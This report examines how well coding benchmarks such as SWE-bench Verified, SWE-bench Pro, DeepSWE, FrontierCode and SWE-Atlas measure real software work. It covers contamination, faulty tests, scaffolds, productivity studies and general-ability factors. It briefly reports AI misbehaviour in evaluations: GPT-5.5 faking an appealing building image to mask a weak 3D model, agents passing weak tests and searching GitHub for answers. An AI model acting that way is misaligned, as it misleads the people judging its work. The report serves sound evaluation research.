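| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public repositories with copyleft licences | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories bought from startups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

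Deng and colleagues chose copyleft code because its licence makes it legally risky to train a commercial model on it. BigCode left such code out of its corpus, but the leading laboratories may not have. One of the benchmark's authors described the licence on Hacker News as a best attempt and said that only the private code is truly safe.

The team also tried to prevent unfair failures. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and gave the model the name of any new function that the tests call. Giving the name would have prevented the `get_annotation` failure in SWE-bench Verified. But these changes also mean that the model doesn't have to work out what the user wants, which is part of an engineer's job.

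In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks but only 9.1% of the commercial ones. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Both models ran in SWE-agent, an open scaffold. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Leaked answers in the public set could also explain some of it, and the scores alone don't show how much each cause contributes.

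OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro directly for leaks, using the same method as for SWE-bench Verified. It found some recall, but this was much rarer and milder than with Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases. The check dates from February 2026, and the public tasks have had more time to enter the training data of models trained since then.

### Faulty tests again

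OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from changes in how people ran the test, since Deng and colleagues' own paper lists four 2025 models at around 40% or higher.

OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher.

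Many of the faulty tasks have narrow or wide tests like those in SWE-bench Verified. Verdent's *What Is SWE-Bench Pro* describes one whose instructions ask for one leading space when converting text to Markdown, but whose hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share that the agents found in their review.

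The list of requirements had therefore not solved the problem, because the tests still came from the original code changes.

An earlier audit by the company Datacurve also found many grading errors in SWE-bench Pro, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reported in May 2026. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from its own new benchmark, DeepSWE. It ran ten model configurations on them, three times each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's tests.

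Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and its sample of 30 tasks is small enough for one bad test to distort the result by producing dozens of wrong rejections. OpenAI's larger audit supports the finding about SWE-bench Pro, but it didn't cover DeepSWE.

Scale AI has since released a second version with 642 validated public tasks, according to Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro*. That is only 89 fewer than before, so if OpenAI is right about the number of broken tasks, Scale must have kept many of them, and either repaired them or left some faulty. Morph also lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, from a collection of developers' reported scores for their own models. If that score is for the original 731 tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 that OpenAI's agents and researchers judged broken. It may have passed weak tests, guessed the details that strict tests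 required or reproduced answers from its training data.

### Issues newer than the model

SWE-rebench keeps collecting new GitHub issues to test models on, as LiveCodeBench does with contest problems. One round used issues filed in 46 repositories between 2 January and 1 March 2026. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, within 1.3 points of each other, but were almost six points apart on the new issues.

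AI Productivity takes the wider gap as a sign that some models owed part of their older scores to contamination. It may be, but the gap would probably have widened even without contamination. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, especially when faulty tasks block the last few points, and a harder test spreads them out again. A model that dropped much further than others with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified would be stronger evidence of contamination.

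Using new issues doesn't make the tests fairer. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that SWE-rebench gives up human checking to include more tasks. Its tasks still rely on tests written for one developer's fix. Scores from different months also come from different tasks. Berndt and colleagues cite a finding from SWE-bench-Live, another benchmark of recent issues, that agents resolve fewer issues in larger repositories. A month with more large projects could therefore lower every model's score.

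### Tasks and tests written from scratch

For DeepSWE, Datacurve had people write 113 new tasks for 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages, instead of reusing old fixes. They also wrote the tests, to check what the program does and not how the code is arranged. Nobody submitted the solutions to those projects. The task descriptions are short compared with the amount of code required.

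This is a good answer to both main faults in SWE-bench Verified. A model can't remember a fix that never existed, and the tests don't come from a pull request that may cover three issues at once. The model could still have learned from a similar feature in another project. Outsiders have done little to check the claim that every task is new. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an audit reposted on Hacker News, checked only one of the 113 tasks. It searched the project's code, pull requests and issues for the feature the task asks for and didn't find it.

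GPT-5.5 led when DeepSWE came out in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, all the models on the current leaderboard run in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and attempt every task four times. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. However, the benchmark has only 113 tasks, which is a small number for ranking models. For a model that solves about half of them, the choice of tasks alone gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce it.

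DeepSWE's tests also can't detect code that works but that colleagues would refuse to accept.

### Acceptance criteria from maintainers

METR had found that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether maintainers would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set the conditions for accepting a solution.

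Some conditions are blockers, and a solution that breaks one scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of everything the solution gets right, including style and readability. The grading uses several methods besides ordinary tests:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Limits on the files and number of lines changed catch agents that alter things nobody asked them to touch.
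- A language model judges qualities such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.
- A language model can adapt the tests to a solution that uses different function names or error messages.

The last method deals with tests that are too strict, but it lets one model change the standard that another model's code must meet, so a careless change could let a wrong solution pass. To check for this, the maintainers tried to pass their own tasks with deliberately bad code. They also wrote unusual but correct solutions to see whether these failed.

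One task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of each multi-line warning, and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

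No ordinary test of the program's output would catch this fault, but a good reviewer would probably mention it. Some reviewers would still accept the change and fix the lines themselves. The task description doesn't specify how to handle long warnings, so the agent has to infer the maintainer's standard. That is realistic, but it makes the criterion harder to distinguish from the unfair hidden requirements in older benchmarks. The difference depends on the maintainer's judgement that a competent contributor would have known the standard.

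In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. That works out to roughly 87% on the easiest 50, so Cognition's emphasis on the 13.4% was one-sided. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice, and its leaderboard now shows version 2.0.

Cognition also says that FrontierCode has 81% fewer grading errors than its rivals. In one place the company applies this figure only to wrongly accepted solutions, and in another to both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions. Like Datacurve, Cognition was comparing its own product with someone else's.

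### Questions, tests and refactoring

In every benchmark above, the agent has to make a fix or add a feature. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) covers three other parts of the job with 284 tasks from 18 repositories. The agent answers a question about how a program works in 124 tasks, writes tests for existing code in 90, and refactors code (improves its structure without changing what it does) in 70.

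To grade an agent's tests, the scoring program runs them on the working code, then again with the function under test replaced by an empty version. Good tests pass the first run and fail the second. In one task, the function processed incoming mail, and the empty version returned 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which all the messages had already been read, so the correct result was also 0 and the test passed on both versions.

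A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, also checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria written by engineers. On refactoring tasks, every model would have passed 60–80% if only the tests had counted, but the best system passed 48.6% under the full criteria. Agents often left the old code beside the new or missed some places that needed changing.

GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, had the highest overall score in the May 2026 paper, 43.5%, but it solved only 29.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. The second figure matters to a user who can't easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. Pass@k doesn't show it, because it counts a task as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds.

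The strict grading also raises doubts, because an answer fails if it misses a single criterion. One question asks why replies to an email service sometimes reach the wrong person. GPT-5.4 set up the service, reproduced the fault and showed its cause, but it failed because it didn't show what happens when a reply matches no contact. The rule also magnifies small grading errors, since an answer about a codebase must meet about ten criteria. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of criteria at random, a perfect answer would fail about 18% of the time. The judge, Opus 4.5, agreed closely but not perfectly with people on a sample of 200 criteria.

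Raghavendra and colleagues also checked for memorisation, because the refactoring solutions come from real pull requests. They compared each successful patch with the gold patch by calculating what share of the distinct lines added by either patch appeared in both. This share averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4 on refactoring, and about 0.1 for the models they checked on test writing. They found no clear evidence of memorisation.

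The refactoring result is less reassuring than it sounds, because two patches of equal length with a score of 0.51 share about two-thirds of their lines rather than half. Much of that overlap isn't evidence of copying, since refactoring often consists of moving existing lines. But the score is an average, so a handful of copied solutions would barely change it. The agents also had internet access, and the team found four refactoring attempts in which they searched GitHub's files. All four attempts failed.

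Each SWE-Atlas task is a single request, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent asks sensible questions or responds well to a reviewer. It also doesn't test running or securing a system.

### The same model in different scaffolds

On any of these benchmarks, the scaffold (the software around the model) can change the score as much as a new model does. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The best score on that benchmark had risen by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

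On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the environments in which the code runs, the limits on how much text a model could process, and its scaffold. When it retested important models, their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gives no figure for the rise, and because it changed all three things together, the rerun doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. Mixing the old and new results in one chart would have made the effect of the upgrade look like progress in the models, so Epoch AI's default chart leaves out the old results.

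Small details of a scaffold can affect a model's score. Epoch AI instructs the model not to change the project's tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match, then fail because the scoring program uses the original tests.

The widest range comes from Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. Gorinova and colleagues list results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine scaffolds. It solved 58.0% of the tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 79.8% in ForgeCode. Some of that range may reflect tuning, because developers can adjust a scaffold until it does well on a known benchmark.

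Raghavendra and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on SWE-Atlas. They ran each of four models in its developer's scaffold and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 23.7% |

All four models did better in their developers' scaffolds, though most of the individual differences are uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about three points. The two leading models also swapped places. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* likewise found that GPT-5.4 models scored higher in Codex than with only a command line. Claude Code gave Opus 4.6 an advantage here but came last of the nine on Terminal-Bench, so no scaffold is simply better than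 the others.

Gorinova and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "this model scores 65%" is incomplete, because comparing two such scores compares two whole systems. They also argue that developers can't tell from a single pass rate which part of an agent failed. They want anyone who publishes a result to name the scaffold and environment, and to include at least one run in which something other than the model changes. They work at Tessl, a company that has built its own agent software, so they have a professional interest in drawing attention to the parts around the model.

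Someone buying Claude Code or Codex needs a score for the whole system, meaning the model and the software around it. People misread that score when they credit the result to the model alone, or expect the same performance from the model in different software. Using one simple scaffold for every model makes the comparison more even, but it underestimates what the models can do in a real product, possibly by a different amount for each model.

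### One number for a broad ability

Better tasks don't help much if it is unclear what their scores measure. Berndt and colleagues studied nine benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, came with a statement of what they measure. The researchers had to infer it for six others. For example, they labelled SWE-bench Pro "software development capability" based on its authors' remark that it captures the complexity of real development. They left out the ninth, FrontierSWE, for lack of information.

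Seven of the eight replacement tests reduce software-engineering ability to a pass rate, the share of tasks for which a solution meets the criteria. The eighth, a test of building web applications, uses the share of user actions that work. Only FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas add a separate result based on quality criteria. The researchers could inspect the tasks in seven of the benchmarks, and only two of those record how hard each task is. For the other five, readers can't easily tell whether a higher score comes from solving hard tasks or a few more easy ones.

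The three reports also share only two benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench Pro appears only in Anthropic's report, and OpenAI's includes SWE-Atlas's questions about code but not the rest of that benchmark. Each developer chooses which results to publish, so it can easily leave out a test on which its model did badly.

Berndt and colleagues object to reading a pass rate as a measure of software engineering in general. They don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid. They didn't check how well each benchmark's builders had tested it, and a benchmark can measure something useful even if nobody has carefully defined what it measures. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas come closer to measuring software engineering in general than SWE-bench Verified did, because they grade more than whether the code works. But their quality scores depend on a language model's judgement, and Berndt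 and colleagues point out that researchers still need to validate what those scores measure.

### Public tasks and private tasks

OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro only because 731 of its tasks are public. Anyone can rerun a public task, read the tests and find the errors. But public tasks and discussions of their solutions can also enter the training data of later models. This will happen to DeepSWE too, even though its tasks were new when Datacurve wrote them.

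Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private for this reason, so outsiders can't check whether the maintainers' criteria are fair or whether the language model applies them correctly. Berndt and colleagues had to leave FrontierCode out of part of their study, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". People who cite its scores have to trust a company that sells a coding agent and ranks other companies' models.

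Private tasks don't stay completely secret either. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the task and the relevant code there. The developer may promise not to train on them, but the evaluator usually can't verify that.

SWE-bench Pro's three sets are a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can look for faults in the public tasks, and Scale can use the 858 held-out tasks to check whether a model has learned the public ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so a lower score on the held-out tasks would prove little by itself. But if one model dropped by 20 points and others with similar public scores dropped by five, contamination would be a likely explanation. Deng and colleagues set these tasks aside for this comparison but published no results from them in their 2025 paper.

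## Do higher scores mean more accepted and finished work?

All the benchmarks described so far judge code by tests or criteria written in advance. Researchers have begun to check whether the scores predict how often projects accept the code and how much work teams finish.

### Asking the maintainers

METR published the most direct comparison for SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches much as they would in their normal work. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest), and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR also included 47 of the original human patches and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch.

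The maintainers would now accept only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. The models' automatic test scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than their raw rates.

The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. This assumption is reasonable if they don't know who wrote the code, but some may have recognised the human patches from their project's history. In that case, the 68% is too high and the corrected rates for the models are too low. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard.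 The models' scores under it were still about half of their test scores.

Maintainers refused some patches because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. They refused others because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the issue, faults the tests had missed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many of its extra passes had poor code quality, so the test scores exaggerated its improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

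METR doesn't conclude that these models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

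METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found far more unfair tests, mainly because the samples differ. OpenAI examined only tasks that its model o3 could not solve reliably, where unfair tests are most likely. METR's patches came from models that often failed because their code was wrong, and its three projects didn't include Django, the source of nearly half the benchmark. A maintainer could also refuse a working patch because of its style. The sample of 27 issues is small, so the true share with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%.

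### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The maintainers in METR's study judged fixes for old issues. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, asked whether a model with a higher benchmark score helps developers with work they choose themselves. This is usually hard to measure because early adopters of a new model may be better programmers or may save their hardest tasks for it.

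Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but a US export-control directive forced it to cut off access for all customers from 12 June to 1 July. Most of the affected developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which created an unusual opportunity to compare the two models in use. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

Some GitHub pull requests written with the agent Claude Code name the model in their description. Hua used these descriptions to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but apparently never used Fable 5. Hua measured the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

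Hua used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other 8,908 developers' merge rate from the change in the Fable 5 users' rate. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of a holiday or other event that might have changed everyone's merge rate at the same time. Suppose the Fable 5 users' rate fell by 3 points when they lost the model, while the other developers' rate fell by 1 point over the same days. The estimated effect of losing the model is then a fall of 3 − 1 = 2 points. The method assumes that the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount if the government had not intervened.

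By this method, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. Developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for everything. It wrote 82% of the pull requests in the sample during the first three days, but 27% after access returned. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 2.7 points for pull requests that used the model (−2.6 to +8.0).

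Hua also studied 1,208 cases in which developers switched from an old model to a new one, across five upgrades in 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old ones on SWE-bench Pro. The developers' merge rates changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

These results are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because merge rates had little room to rise. In the two weeks before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of its future users' pull requests were merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only about 7 points. A rise of 4.3 points, the top of the confidence interval, would mean Fable 5 rescued more than half of the pull requests that would otherwise have missed that window. The results are therefore consistent with both no effect and a large effect on the few pull requests that fail.

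A merge also showed little more than the author's own satisfaction. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. In other open-source data, from *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. If Fable 5 writes code that colleagues are more willing to accept, a study of people who merge their own work would probably not show it.

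Task difficulty may also have changed. A developer might attempt a redesign with Fable 5 that seemed too risky with Opus 4.8, and harder work is less likely to be merged. Hua found no clear change in the length of the descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of new features, but these are poor measures of difficulty. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, SWE-bench Pro may measure a real improvement that these developers weren't using.

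The estimate is also noisy. Fable 5 wasn't available before its release or during the suspension, yet the estimated merge rates in those two periods differed by 2.6 points. That difference is larger than the estimated effect of the model. Only about 7% of the pull requests that the Fable 5 users opened during the suspension included a line crediting Claude, so the main estimate covers a small part of their work.

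The number of merged pull requests is more informative because it has no upper limit. Developers who switched to a new model merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). The Fable 5 users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, slightly more than the 4.8 they opened before the model existed. So a stronger model apparently didn't lead to many more changes right away. It may still have saved developers time or let them make more ambitious changes.

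METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids several of these problems because everyone worked on the same task and could keep improving the result. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and the two models are 27 points apart on SWE-bench Pro, a much larger gap than in the suspension study. But the pilot shows that a higher-scoring model can save a lot of time when the task is hard enough.

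### Timing developers with and without AI

Earlier experiments tested whether AI helped at all. The best known is METR's trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. The best models of the time solved roughly 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified, so a model that could fix about half of the benchmark's issues by itself didn't necessarily save an experienced developer any time.

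METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A negative number in the table means developers were faster with AI.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
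| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These figures probably understate how much AI helped in the second trial. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time.

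Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Surveys don't settle the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first figure covers a period when METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down, although the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value. METR's staff, who knew that developers' beliefs in the trial had differed from the measured results, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

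### More code, but not as many more releases

Companies usually measure the amount of code their developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The records cover 802 developers over 28 months.

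By April 2026, an active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order. Some of this increase came from company-wide changes. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing over many months. A comparison of the weeks before and after a model upgrade, like Hua's, would miss most of an effect that builds this slowly.

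Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates. Developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was 12%, which could be due to chance. SWE-bench's issues come from long-established projects, but good scores on them didn't mean that AI helped this company most with its old code.

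He and colleagues also looked for jumps in output when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They found some, but also found an equally large jump at a test date in August 2025, before any of the three models came out. Their data therefore show that using AI is associated with more output, but not whether a model with higher scores adds more.

The extra code created more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring about quality, but this measure misses faults that developers fixed without reversing the change and code that will be hard to maintain.

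*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. Agents made developers produce more code, but software output rose less. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools they studied: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software published for people to use.

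| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At 0, it can't do so at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, the output of a stage is

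Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. If A doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by only 21%. Even with an unlimited amount of code, Y can't rise by more than 26%, because people still have to do their part. So a model can be far better at writing code, as its score says, without a team finishing much more software.

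In four large app stores and download sites, people published more apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The new apps may be worse, or users may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for internal use, which accounts for much of programmers' work.

Anthropic reports an even larger rise in code, with its staff merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa estimates that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so it would be too high if models write longer code to do the same thing.

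### Whole projects for a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an agent can finish an entire job. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had done the work for pay. Each has a written brief, the files needed and the freelancer's finished product. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects include 3D animation, architecture, data analysis and game development.

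People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This rise, from about six projects to almost a hundred, is strong evidence that models have become much better at finishing work a client might pay for.

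The study by Mazeika and colleagues is only indirect evidence about coding benchmarks, because most of its projects aren't software engineering. It left out back-end development (the parts of a program that users don't see), because judges could not easily check it in a web browser, and projects that required talking to the client. Scores on coding benchmarks rose during the same year, but so did scores on many other tests, so the timing doesn't show that coding scores in particular predict finished projects.

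A model can score much higher on a coding benchmark than on a test of finished work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro but only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

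Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace them with a model. The team adjusted this automatic judge until it accepted the same share of work from four older models as people had, 3.3%. It then accepted far too much work from two newer models. Newer models can also produce work that looks better than it is. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was much less impressive. Coding benchmarks that use a model to judge quality, such as FrontierCode, may have a similar problem and need to be checked against human reviewers again as models improve.

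### Which improvements each measure can detect

A new model might save time, write code that colleagues are happier to accept, or handle harder jobs. No single outcome measure would reliably detect all of these.

| Outcome | Improvement it can detect | Improvement it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review by maintainers | Clearer code, or fixes that work better | Time saved, or faults that appear only in use |
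| Share of pull requests merged | Fewer abandoned changes | Better code, if authors already merge nearly everything themselves |
| Time per task in a randomised trial | Faster work on tasks that people agree to do without AI | Work that they would attempt only with AI |
| Number of merged pull requests | More changes | More value per change, or less work for reviewers |
| Releases and app use | More finished software that people use | Better internal software, or gains held up at a later stage |
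| Remote Labor Index | More complete jobs that a client would accept | Back-end work, or better communication with a client |

A benchmark can therefore predict one outcome but not another. METR found that SWE-bench Verified scores gave some indication of which models' patches maintainers would accept, but greatly overstated how many. The Fable 5 study found no clear link between SWE-bench Pro scores and merge rates, but the merge rates were very unlikely to show a link even if one existed.

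To test predictive validity properly, researchers would need to randomly assign models with different scores to developers for months, without telling them which model they had, and record how much code colleagues accepted, how long reviews took and what went wrong later. Such a study would have to be large. Hua calculates that detecting a 3-point change in merge rate after a single upgrade takes about 650 to 1,500 developers who switch models. The company that He and colleagues studied had 802 developers and detailed records of their pull requests and reviews, but these didn't show which model each developer used.

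## Does success on coding tests indicate general problem-solving ability?

The claim that a high coding score indicates general ability could mean that models good at code tend to be good at other things, that training on code improves a model's other abilities, or that solving coding problems requires a general ability. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, if developers work on improving both coding and legal skills, the best coding models will also be the best at legal questions, even if training on code doesn't improve their legal ability.

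### Scores that rise together

Models that are good at coding tend to be good at other things. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Rankings are thus only modestly more similar when two tests share a subject.

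Psychologists noticed a similar pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and developed factor analysis to study it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how to apply the method to language models, with benchmarks in place of test questions and models in place of people. In the simplest version, the score of model i on benchmark j is

score = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's general level, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly scores on the benchmark depend on that level, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to that model on that benchmark. If every benchmark's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation is 0.72, and the general factor accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on the first benchmark (0.9²) and 64% on the second (0.8²).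 Researchers usually add another factor only if it explains more of the variation than a factor found in random numbers would.

Recent studies all find that one large factor accounts for much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. Its share is about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, from 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest share, 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. The comparable share for people taking cognitive tests is typically 40–60%.

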